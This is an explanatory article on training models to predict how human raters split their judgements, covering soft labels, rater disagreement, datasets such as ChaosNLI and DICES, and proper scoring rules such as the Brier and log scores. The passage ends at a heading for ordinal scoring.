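# Predicting the distribution of human judgements: how models are trained to do it and how their predictions should be scored

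## When several people judge the same item

In machine learning, predicting the distribution of human judgements means estimating what share of people would give each possible rating to an item, such as a pair of sentences, an image or a chatbot's reply. Developers usually have a few people rate each item, keep the most common rating, and train a model to reproduce it. This works well enough when people agree, but they disagree on many questions about language and some about images. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for the part of this disagreement that comes from plausible differences of interpretation or opinion rather than from inattention.

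Much of the research uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which people read a premise and a hypothesis and decide how the two relate. They choose entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely correct, contradiction if it makes it definitely incorrect, and neutral if it does neither. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) describes a typical split among 100 people as 62 for entailment, 25 for neutral and 13 for contradiction, without attaching it to particular sentences. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) includes a real pair with a similar split. The premise is "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again" and the hypothesis is "Sir James thinks it's absurd". For this pair, 63 people chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. Someone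 who nods at a remark probably agrees with it, but the premise never states what Sir James thinks, so neutral is also defensible.

The sentence pair is the item. Each person who judges it is a rater (many papers write "annotator"), and one rater's judgement of one item is a vote. A hard label is a single label for the item, usually the majority vote, which here is entailment. A soft label is the list of observed vote shares, here 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. The human judgement distribution gives, for each possible rating, the share of a stated population of raters who would choose it if all of them judged the item.

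### What a majority vote keeps and discards

A majority vote keeps only the most popular answer. In the 62/25/13 example, it discards the 25 votes for neutral and the 13 for contradiction, along with how close the vote was. Jiang and de Marneffe list one NLI pair on which the votes split 97/3/0 and another, about whether a park "used to be named after Corbett", on which they split 36/34/30. Both receive the hard label "entailment", as does a 62/25/13 pair, so a model given only hard labels cannot distinguish the three.

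When an item has only a few raters, their most popular answer can differ from that of a larger group. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new votes on each of a set of pairs from two older NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They used pairs on which exactly three of the five original raters had chosen the majority label. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral. Because the pairs were selected for disagreement, the 25% and 32% rates are a poor guide to NLI data in general. The pairs whose label changed make up about 4% and 5% of the full SNLI and MNLI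 development sets they came from.

Entropy gives a single number for how widely the votes spread. For shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where a category without votes contributes zero. If everyone agrees, the entropy is zero. For the example,

H = 0.62 × 0.478 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.13 × 2.040 ≈ 0.91.

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. With three categories, the highest possible value is ln 3, about 1.10 nats, for an even split. Papers use different units, so their figures are easy to misread. Kohli uses logarithms to base 2, which turns the same 0.91 nats into 1.31 bits. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, normalise entropy for the number of categories, so that an even split scores 1 and the example scores 0.83. They report a mean of 0.59 for the pairs that Nie and colleagues collected, so the 62/25/13 split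 is rather more divided than average, even among contested pairs.

Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the categories. This is harmless for nominal ratings, whose categories have no order, such as the three NLI labels or the names of animals, but it matters for ordinal ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, give the example of two questions, one asking whether the reader has seen an alien craft and the other whether the reader has ever seen an alien. Four raters scored how closely the second paraphrases the first, on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The entropy of these answers is ln 4, about 1.39 nats. It would be the same if they had answered 2, 3, 4 and 5, even though all four would then have judged the questions more or less equivalent.

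### How a classifier can express a split

Nothing in the design of a modern classifier confines it to one answer. For each item, the network first computes one raw score per category, called a logit, which may be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by their total, which makes the values sum to one:

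*pⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σ exp(*sₖ*).

If a network gives scores of 1.56 for entailment, 0.65 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, the exponentials are about 4.76, 1.92 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 7.67, gives 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. So a network can reproduce the example exactly if training leads it to the right scores.

Only the gaps between the scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten to all three changes nothing. Widening the gaps makes the output more confident. Tripling all three scores changes the probabilities to roughly 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. Entailment still comes first, so a test that checks only the top answer would not detect the change. Some versions of softmax divide every score by a constant, the temperature, before taking exponentials. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this when it reads probabilities off a language model. With the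 original scores, a temperature of 2 would flatten the probabilities to about 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22.

A hard label amounts to the target 1, 0, 0. Softmax can approach that target but never reach it with finite scores, so training on hard labels always favours pushing the scores for that item further apart. Singh and colleagues attribute the problem to how developers represent the data, not to what the model can express. A softmax output of 0.62 therefore does not by itself mean "62% of people". Whether it matches any share of people depends on how the model was trained and has to be checked against votes.

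### Vote shares and population shares

Readers, and some researchers, easily confuse the soft label, which is the observed share of votes, with the human judgement distribution, which is the underlying share in the population from which the raters came. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use the term "human judgment distribution" for the shares among 100 crowd workers. Confusing the two does little harm with that many votes but a great deal with only five.

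Suppose that 62% of a large population would choose entailment. A random sample of 100 raters will typically miss that figure by about five percentage points. A sample of five cannot match it, because five votes can produce only shares of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. In about 28% of such samples, entailment would get fewer than three votes.

Jiang and de Marneffe's examples show the same point with real votes. In the original MNLI data, five of their pairs each received three votes for entailment, two for neutral and none for contradiction. When 100 people judged each pair, entailment received 97, 90, 68, 63 and 45 votes. The same soft label of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 therefore stood for near-unanimity on one pair and a neutral majority on another. The pairs were chosen to illustrate different sources of disagreement, so they are not a random sample.

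Even 100 votes per item leave some doubt about the majority label. Nie and colleagues collected another 100 votes per item from a separate group of raters, on 200 randomly chosen items from each part of their dataset. The two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs.

The "population" in the definition also needs to be specified. Nie and colleagues used raters from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk who had passed a test on easy items. For the SNLI and MNLI pairs, 39.9% of candidates failed that test, and later accuracy checks blocked 14.1%. Such screening removes careless workers, but the votes then estimate the judgements of people who agree with the consensus on clear cases, not those of English speakers in general. More votes from the same pool would reduce the sampling error but not the difference between these two groups.

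### The main datasets

ChaosNLI, the dataset of Nie and colleagues, contains 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. It also contains 1,532 items from a related task, αNLI, in which raters choose the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end.

The standard resource for images is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Over 2,500 people sorted the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a widely used image collection, into ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which Peterson and colleagues considered an advantage because sharp photographs would have produced too little disagreement to study. Disagreement is still limited. Even in a subset of 1,103 images that Singh and colleagues sampled evenly across levels of entropy to include more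 contested ones, the mean normalised entropy was only 0.24.

DICES-990, a chatbot safety dataset from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Its 173 raters lived in the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that simulate human behaviour, reproduces an example in which the bot says "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though", and raters must decide whether that is unsafe for any reason, answering yes, no or unsure. In DICES itself, this overall vote is computed from a rater's answers to 24 detailed safety questions. A single "yes" makes the vote "unsafe", and if there is no "yes", a single "unsure" makes it "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues report 60 to 70 raters per conversation, while *SimBench* reports an average of 72 responses. Part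 of the difference may come from the 13 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues flagged as unreliable, since the full count of ratings includes them.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset with fewer votes per item but a better-defined population, because its raters match the United States in sex, age and race. They rated the politeness of workplace emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments, both on scales from 1 to 5.

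The other four datasets in the table come from the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks. These are open competitions in which research teams train systems on common datasets that preserve the individual votes, and the organisers score the predictions. The 2021 edition covered text and images, the 2023 edition focused on subjective questions such as hate speech and misogyny, and the 2025 edition added ordinal ratings and a second task, predicting how each rater would vote.

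| Dataset | What raters judge | Ratings | Items | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (SNLI and MNLI parts) | Relation between premise and hypothesis | 3, nominal | 3,113 | 100 |
| ChaosNLI (αNLI part) | Likelier of two explanations | 2, nominal | 1,532 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10H | Category of a small image | 10, nominal | 10,000 | 51 on average |
| DICES-990 | Safety of a chatbot's reply | Yes, no, unsure | 990 | About 70 |
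| POPQUORN, politeness | Emails | 1 to 5, ordinal | 3,718 | 6.7 on average |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | Reddit comments | 1 to 5, ordinal | 1,500 | 8.7 on average |
| LeWiDi-2025: CSC | Sarcasm in a reply | 1 to 6, ordinal | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
| LeWiDi-2025: MP | Irony in a reply, nine languages | Yes or no | 18,778 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average |
| LeWiDi-2025: Par | Whether two questions are paraphrases | −5 to 5, ordinal | 500 | 4 |
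| LeWiDi-2025: VEN | Relation between premise and hypothesis | 3, nominal, several allowed | 500 | 1 to 6 |

Only four people rated VEN, but each could assign more than one label to a pair, so an item can have as many as six labels. Its soft labels therefore record the share of raters who applied each of the three categories, and these shares need not sum to one. Par also had just four raters, the same four for every item. Their votes fully record those four people's judgements but are weak evidence of how anyone else would judge the items.

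Most datasets have far fewer raters per item than those at the top of the table. Aroyo and colleagues put the normal number at three to five per conversation, and Kohli gives the same range for most benchmarks in language processing, adding that very few reach 50. Shares calculated from so few votes are coarse, and they distort the scores of models tested against them. The main obstacle to collecting more votes is money. Nie and colleagues paid up to about five cents a vote, or about $23,000 at that rate for the 464,500 votes in ChaosNLI. MNLI contains about 433,000 pairs, most of them with a single label, and collecting 100 votes on each at the same rate would cost more than $2 million.

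## What the spread of judgements measures, and whether it is the right target

A soft label of 0.6 and 0.4 shows that raters split, but not why. Some raters may have made mistakes, the item may allow two readings, the raters may have lasting differences of opinion, or the same people might have answered differently on another day. The cause matters because a developer may want a model to reproduce differences of opinion but is unlikely to want it to reproduce mistakes.

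### Four causes of a split vote

Mistakes are the simplest cause of disagreement between raters. In one NLI pair from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the premise puts the price of a newspaper preprint as low as "5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One of four raters chose entailment and gave the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". At least a month later, all four raters rejected that reason, including the one who had written it.

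Sometimes the item is ambiguous. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that people can also disagree about an NLI pair when they all read the text the same way but it makes the hypothesis only probable. For instance, raters may agree that Sir James's nod probably means he finds something absurd, but disagree about whether "probably" is enough for entailment. For pairs with several distinct readings, *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing an unambiguous version for each reading and classifying the versions separately.

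Lasting differences between people can split the votes even on a clear item. Chew and colleagues imagine two raters who each judge the remark "You're being ridiculous" twice. One finds it offensive both times, and the other never does. Some of these differences are in knowledge. In another of their examples, a rater with medical expertise twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as true, while a rater without that expertise twice marks it as false.

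Finally, one person may answer the same question differently on different days, through tiredness, distraction or real indecision. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When a phrase recurred weeks or months later, the expert repeated the earlier decision more than 99% of the time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labelled the functions of passages in ancient literary texts several times. In two of the texts, the separate attempts started a function at the same place no more often than chance, although they often started it one step earlier or later. In *MultiOrg* (2024), two raters marked organoids (small lab-grown clusters of tissue) in microscope images, and each generally differed less from their own earlier work than from the other rater's.

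Chew and colleagues combine these causes in one model. The vote of rater *i* on item *j* on occasion *t* depends on five quantities:

*Yᵢⱼₜ* ~ *f*(*μⱼ* + *δᵢⱼ*, *βⱼ*, *ρᵢ*, *σᵢⱼₜ*).

Here *μⱼ* is the population's shared interpretation of item *j*, *δᵢⱼ* is rater *i*'s lasting departure from it, and *βⱼ* is the item's difficulty. The term *ρᵢ* covers habits the rater brings to every item, such as strictness, and *σᵢⱼₜ* covers whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Mistakes have no separate term, so slips are included in *σᵢⱼₜ* and recurring misunderstandings in *ρᵢ*.

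Most datasets contain only one vote per rater per item, which is too little to tell *δ* from *σ*. Suppose that 60% of people would always call a comment offensive and 40% never would. The soft label would be the same if everyone called the comment offensive on 60% of days. Telling these two populations apart requires a second round of votes, in which everyone in the first would repeat their answer but only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the second would.

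### A model's own ignorance

A model can also output 0.6 and 0.4 because it has learned too little. Machine learning researchers usually call this epistemic uncertainty and reserve "aleatoric" for the spread that would remain however much the model learned. Singh and colleagues, however, use "epistemic" for ambiguity in the data itself. Either kind of uncertainty can easily occur without the other. A weak model may divide its probability among several cities when asked for the capital of Italy, on which people agree, while a good model may predict with high confidence that raters will split 60 to 40 over a joke.

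Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether the probabilities from an ordinary NLI classifier match the split among people. They trained the language model BERT on single labels and compared its softmax output with dozens of human judgements per pair. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the 289 pairs on which BERT's top answer matched both the original label and the new majority. The cross-entropy between output and votes (lower is closer) was 0.37, whereas votes drawn at random from BERT's own output would have scored 0.03. BERT's confidence also seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the pair. It nearly always spread its probability over several labels on one dataset and usually concentrated it on a single label on another.

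### Whether splits persist

The main experiment in the same study tested whether disagreement is random error around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 raters on Mechanical Turk. Raters moved a slider from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After they removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs, with an average of 39 judgements each. They also rescaled each rater's scores so that a tendency to use the ends of the slider would not be counted as disagreement.

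If everyone perceives the same answer and adds random error, the scores for a pair should form one bell curve, wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. If raters fall into camps, a mixture of several curves should fit better. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten judgements, fitted both kinds of model to the rest, and checked which model gave those ten the higher probability. A second peak that came from a few stray votes would not help predict other people's votes.

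One curve was enough for most pairs, but in 20% of pairs the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the single curve and the mixture differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen judgements better. In one of the divided pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. The result is strong evidence that independent mistakes by raters don't explain all of the disagreement. Many raters could still share a misunderstanding, which would also appear in the unseen judgements. Two bell curves can also fit a single lopsided peak, so the 20% figure is rough.

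Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree only because isolated sentences leave too much to the imagination, and found that extra context didn't bring them together. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each with a related word, and asked for judgements on the words alone, on the full sentences, or with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of the scores rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could account for some of this, but it should widen a single peak, not create a second one, and the advantage of the mixture over the single curve also grew, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences. That advantage then stayed level at 0.22 for paragraphs, so the last rise in variance may well be due to fatigue.

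### What raters think of their own reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from defensible differences by asking the raters. Their dataset, VariErr NLI, is the source of the VEN data in the LeWiDi-2025 competition. The four raters were Master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They labelled 500 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, each rater saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgements across the four raters.

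Raters approved 88.6% of their own explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if nobody who chose it approved their own explanation for it. By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of different labels per item only from 1.76 to 1.50. A stricter test, which required at least two of the three other raters to approve an explanation, reduced the average to 1.28.

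So errors are common on contested items, but they don't explain most of the disagreement. The exact rates deserve some caution. ChaosNLI contains pairs selected for disagreement, so 14.7% is a poor guide to the rate in NLI generally. A rater who reads three colleagues' reasons may also change their mind without having made a slip, while others may recognise their own reason and defend it.

VariErr also shows why deleting unpopular votes is a poor way to clean a soft label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of the 100 crowd workers in ChaosNLI had chosen each one. Among the 100 labels with the least support, 35 were errors, more than twice the overall rate of 14.7%. But for each of the other 65, the rater who gave the label still accepted a reason for it.

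Chew and colleagues reanalysed the second round to see whether the four raters behaved as if they were measuring one shared truth. They estimated how much the chance of approval varied with the item (variance 0.94), the judge (1.16), the writer of the explanation (0.02) and the particular pairing of writer and judge (0.23). They conclude that individual truths describe the data better than a shared one, but the figures look more mixed. By their own criterion, individual truths should make the variances for writers and pairings much larger than the variance for items, and both are smaller. The large variance for judges may only mean that some of the four were stricter than others. As Chew and colleagues accept, raters can also agree with each other because they share a shortcut or the same training.

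### The case for the distribution as the target

In a position paper, Plank proposes the term "human label variation" in preference to "disagreement", which implies that two conflicting answers cannot both hold. The term covers differences of interpretation and opinion, a rater's own uncertainty, and cases with several correct answers, but not errors. Plank argues that ignoring this variation harms data collection, model training and evaluation, and urges researchers to publish individual votes. Plank accepts that some questions have a single true answer, such as whether an image contains a bird, and lists separating error from variation as an unsolved problem. A soft label contains both, so it does not directly measure human label variation in Plank's sense.

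Singh and colleagues argue that where raters legitimately disagree, the distribution of votes is "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it". This argument depends on four premises: that the votes carry information about the item, that this information is not mostly error, that some stated population of raters is the right standard, and that people who use the model need to know how raters are divided.

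There is good evidence that the spread of judgements carries information, at least for language inference. When a second peak in the judgements helps to predict unseen votes, it reflects something about the sentence pair and not just the people who happened to rate it. Nie and colleagues, who treat disagreement as an intrinsic property of a population, found that the majority label from a new group of 100 raters usually, though not always, matched the original one.

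VariErr mostly supports the premise about error, but only for trained raters who had to explain their choices. Crowd workers who label items quickly for a few cents may well make more mistakes. Errors also distort small shares the most. If every rater would choose entailment on reflection but one vote in twenty is a mistake, the soft label will show 5% dissent even though the raters agree.

Even when both premises hold, the votes are a noisy estimate of the distribution of human judgements, even if there is no single true label to estimate. The politeness data that Singh and colleagues use has fewer than seven votes per email.

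### The rival view: one true label

An older tradition holds that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is evidence about who is reliable. Its classic method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene on the error rates of observers. They assume that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each answer when a given category is true, and that raters err independently of one another. If *p_c* is the share of items in category *c*, and *π_r*(*v* | *c*) is the probability that rater *r* votes *v* when *c* is true, then

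P(*c* is true | votes) ∝ *p_c* × Π *π_r*(*v_r* | *c*),

where the product runs over the raters of the item. Nobody knows the error rates or the true labels at the start, so the method alternates between them. It takes the vote shares as a first guess at the truth, estimates each rater's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle.

Weighting votes by each rater's accuracy can favour the minority's answer. Suppose that two raters who are right 60% of the time vote "no", one who is right 95% of the time votes "yes", and the two answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The odds for "yes" are then (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 8.4 to 1, or a probability of about 89%.

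This output looks like a soft label, but it is a degree of belief about which answer is true, so it moves towards certainty as votes accumulate. If 100 raters are each right 60% of the time and split 62 to 38, the odds that the majority answer is true are 1.5²⁴, or nearly 17,000 to 1. The distribution of human judgements would still be about 62 to 38.

For factual questions, the right target is the belief rather than the vote share. In the vitamin D example, the vote share among laypeople would measure how widespread a misconception is, and a model that reproduced it would be a poor source of medical information. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, take this view of two COVID-19 datasets, although they train on soft labels to recover the true label more accurately. They test only on items with high agreement or very confident raters, where the true label is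 fairly certain. This fits their aim but leaves contested items untested.

The method of Dawid and Skene also needs plenty of overlapping votes. Wu and colleagues used an enhanced version to make training labels and scored the resulting classifiers with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that gives every category equal weight. On tweets with four categories, the method scored 71.7, slightly better than the 71.0 for simple soft labels. On a smaller dataset with ten categories, it scored 19.6, while soft labels scored 68.2. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score to the number of categories and the shortage of examples. With ten categories, there are 90 separate probabilities to estimate for every rater.

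The model has a deeper problem with questions of offence or safety, because it treats any consistent departure from the inferred truth as unreliability. If a minority of raters recognises an insult that the others miss, the model will tend to give their votes less weight on the items where they know more. If the minority instead has different standards, there may be no single truth to recover.

### Whose judgements, and which groups they hide

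A distribution of judgements describes a particular group of people, and researchers choose very different groups. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski accepted only raters in five English-speaking countries and kept the instructions short, because they wanted the inferences that ordinary readers make. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used four people trained in linguistics.

In DICES-350, a companion to DICES-990, a single group of American raters judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority vote with a trust-and-safety expert's label, and the two differed on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A company that wants to enforce its own safety policy would use the expert's label, while one that wants to know how users will react needs the crowd's judgements. Whether a stated population is the right standard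 therefore depends on the purpose, which cannot be settled by a statistical test.

A diverse crowd does not automatically represent the public either. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age group and race. The 104 raters they kept included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. Equal numbers make comparisons between groups more reliable, but the pooled vote share then doesn't estimate the share in the US population.

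One conversation in this dataset shows how much the mix of raters can matter. A user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among White raters 36% called it unsafe, and among Black raters 70%. If a pool were split equally between these two groups, 53% would call it unsafe. With nine White raters to every Black rater, only 39% would, even if every rater's judgement stayed the same. Homan and colleagues picked this example to make a point, and with about two dozen raters in each group, the percentages for White and Black raters could both easily be off by ten points.

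It also shows that a pooled distribution can hide differences between groups. The same 61 votes for "unsafe" could have come evenly from every group, and a model trained on the total could not distinguish the two cases. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) test for such differences by dividing the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference, and a higher ratio means that the group has a distinct view. To check whether a high ratio could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a ratio at least as extreme.

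Single demographic categories often miss differences between raters. Across 252 raters and 1,340 DICES conversations, Homan and colleagues found that neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but that some combinations did. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold the rating "safe". These combinations explain only a little of the overall variation, since including them raised the share attributed to the model's general predictors from about 28% to 30%. Publishing a separate distribution for every group would therefore reveal some real differences, but each distribution would be based on fewer votes. Predicting each rater's judgements individually is another way to show differences between groups.

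Quality checks also affect who is in the pool. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, answered at a suspicious speed or kept giving the same response, then inspected their answers by hand before excluding anyone. But an honest rater from a small minority would also disagree with others often. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 of their 509 raters for poor agreement with others and another 37 who had given too few usable answers. Putting the 37 back did not change their overall conclusions, but that does not show what effect including the 14 would have had. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences of belief from noise in DICES needs further work.

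### When the split changes a decision

The premise that users need to know how judgements split has been directly tested the least. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that a model should pass on the uncertainty so that whatever uses its output can decide how to handle it. Singh and colleagues assert that an honest "60% confident" is worth more than a false 100%. Neither study measured whether anyone made better decisions with this information.

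There is nevertheless a clear case in principle for predicting the distribution when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a company considers it four times as bad to show a reader a reply they would judge unsafe as to withhold one they would judge safe. If a share *p* of readers would judge the reply unsafe, the average harm per reader is 4*p* from showing it and 1 − *p* from withholding it, so the company should withhold it whenever *p* exceeds 0.2. If 3% of readers would judge one reply unsafe and 30% would judge another unsafe, both replies have the majority label "safe", but the company should show only the first. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and the majority label would be enough. If the company also cared whether the 30% came mainly from one group, it would need more than the pooled distribution.

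## Proper scoring rules: scores that reward the true distribution

A company that uses the predicted share of offended readers to decide which replies to withhold needs a way to check the prediction. It can never observe the true share, only votes, and a single vote of "safe" doesn't refute a prediction that 30% of people would vote "unsafe". Weather forecasters have the same problem, because a 30% chance of rain is compatible with a dry day. They score every forecast against what happened, using a formula that gives the best long-run average score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general principle,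 in 1956.

### The definition

A scoring rule *S*(*p*, *i*) gives a number to a predicted distribution *p* when the observed vote is for category *i*. If the votes come from a population with true shares *q*, the expected score of the prediction is

*S*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *qᵢ* *S*(*p*, *i*).

The rule is proper if, for every *p* and *q*,

*S*(*q*, *q*) ≤ *S*(*p*, *q*),

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *p* = *q*. In words, no other prediction can expect a better score than the true distribution, and under a strictly proper rule no other prediction can even match it. Lower scores are better under this convention, which most recent papers follow. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard review, treat scores as rewards and so reverse the inequality.

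Some scores fail this test, including the linear score, which is the probability a model gave to the observed vote. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". In the 62/25/13 example, a model that predicts exactly these shares would score 0.62² + 0.25² + 0.13² ≈ 0.46 per vote on average, while a model that puts all its probability on entailment would score 0.62. A developer who chose models by this score would therefore favour ones that exaggerate the share of the most common label.

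### Why the Brier and log scores are proper

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote, which counts as 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. For a vote for category *i*, this comes to

Σ (*pⱼ* − *yⱼ*)² = Σ *pⱼ*² − 2*pᵢ* + 1.

Averaging over the population replaces *pᵢ* with Σ *qⱼpⱼ*. Adding and subtracting Σ *qⱼ*² then completes the square:

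Σ *pⱼ*² − 2 Σ *qⱼpⱼ* + 1 = Σ (*pⱼ* − *qⱼ*)² + (1 − Σ *qⱼ*²).

The term in brackets doesn't depend on the prediction, so the model can't change it. The other term is the squared distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

The log score is −ln *pᵢ*, so its average is −Σ *qᵢ* ln *pᵢ*. The true distribution would score −Σ *qᵢ* ln *qᵢ*, which is its entropy. The difference between the two is

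Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To prove that it is never negative, take the fact that ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1, and apply it to *pᵢ*/*qᵢ* for every category that somebody would choose:

Σ *qᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) ≤ Σ *qᵢ*(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ* − 1) = Σ *pᵢ* − Σ *qᵢ* ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence. It reaches zero only if *pᵢ* = *qᵢ* in every category, so the log score is strictly proper too.

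Both proofs split the expected score into a penalty for the wrong prediction and a remainder that depends only on how divided people are. Gneiting and Raftery show that, under the lower-is-better convention, any strictly concave function of the distribution can serve as the remainder, and each one generates its own strictly proper score. So there are infinitely many strictly proper scores, which is a problem when they rank predictions differently.

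### Why accuracy cannot reward a split

Accuracy gives a model one point when its most probable category matches the vote and zero otherwise. In the running example, every prediction that ranks entailment first scores 0.62 on average, whether it gives entailment a probability of 0.40 or 0.99. No prediction has a higher average, so reporting the true split gets the best possible score, but so does any other prediction that ranks entailment first. Gneiting and Raftery therefore class accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, and *Properization* (2018) defends that classification against bloggers who had called accuracy improper.

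Scoring against the majority label instead of individual votes doesn't change this, because all of these predictions would then get a full point.

### From single votes to soft labels

Datasets with several raters allow two ways of scoring. A researcher can score the prediction against each vote and take the average, or can compare the prediction directly with the soft label. For the Brier and log scores, these turn out to be nearly the same calculation. The algebra above used only the fact that the shares sum to one, so it also holds for the observed shares *h* of an item's *n* votes:

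mean Brier score = Σ (*pⱼ* − *hⱼ*)² + (1 − Σ *hⱼ*²)

mean log score = KL(*h* ‖ *p*) + *H*(*h*),

where *H*(*h*) is the entropy of the votes. These equations are exact, for five votes as much as for a hundred. The final term in each is the same for every model, so two models scored on an item will differ by the same amount whichever way the researcher does it.

This justifies the common practice of treating the squared distance to the soft label as a proper score. Kohli, for example, reports it as "Brier-soft" and describes it as strictly proper. Properness is defined for scores of single outcomes, but the description is fair because the squared distance equals the mean Brier score minus a constant. Other distances lack this guarantee. The sum of absolute differences, for instance, corresponds to no proper score.

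The equivalence requires every item to have the same number of votes. Otherwise, pooling all the votes gives more weight to items with more votes, while averaging the distances weights every item equally. On a dataset such as MP, where the number of votes per item ranges from 2 to 21, the two procedures could favour different models.

The constants also make raw scores hard to compare across datasets. For the 62/25/13 item, the constant in the Brier equation is 0.536, so a perfect prediction scores 0.536 per vote, compared with 0 on a unanimous item. A model's average may look worse on ChaosNLI than on CIFAR-10H because people disagree more about the sentences than about the images. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about comparing weather forecasts across places and seasons.

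Meteorologists often deal with this by reporting a skill score, which is 0 for a simple reference forecast and 1 for a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although with the Brier score on yes/no events, forecasters gain less from misreporting as forecasts accumulate. Reporting the squared distance or KL divergence leaves out the constant and keeps the score proper.

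### Ordered ratings and the ranked probability score

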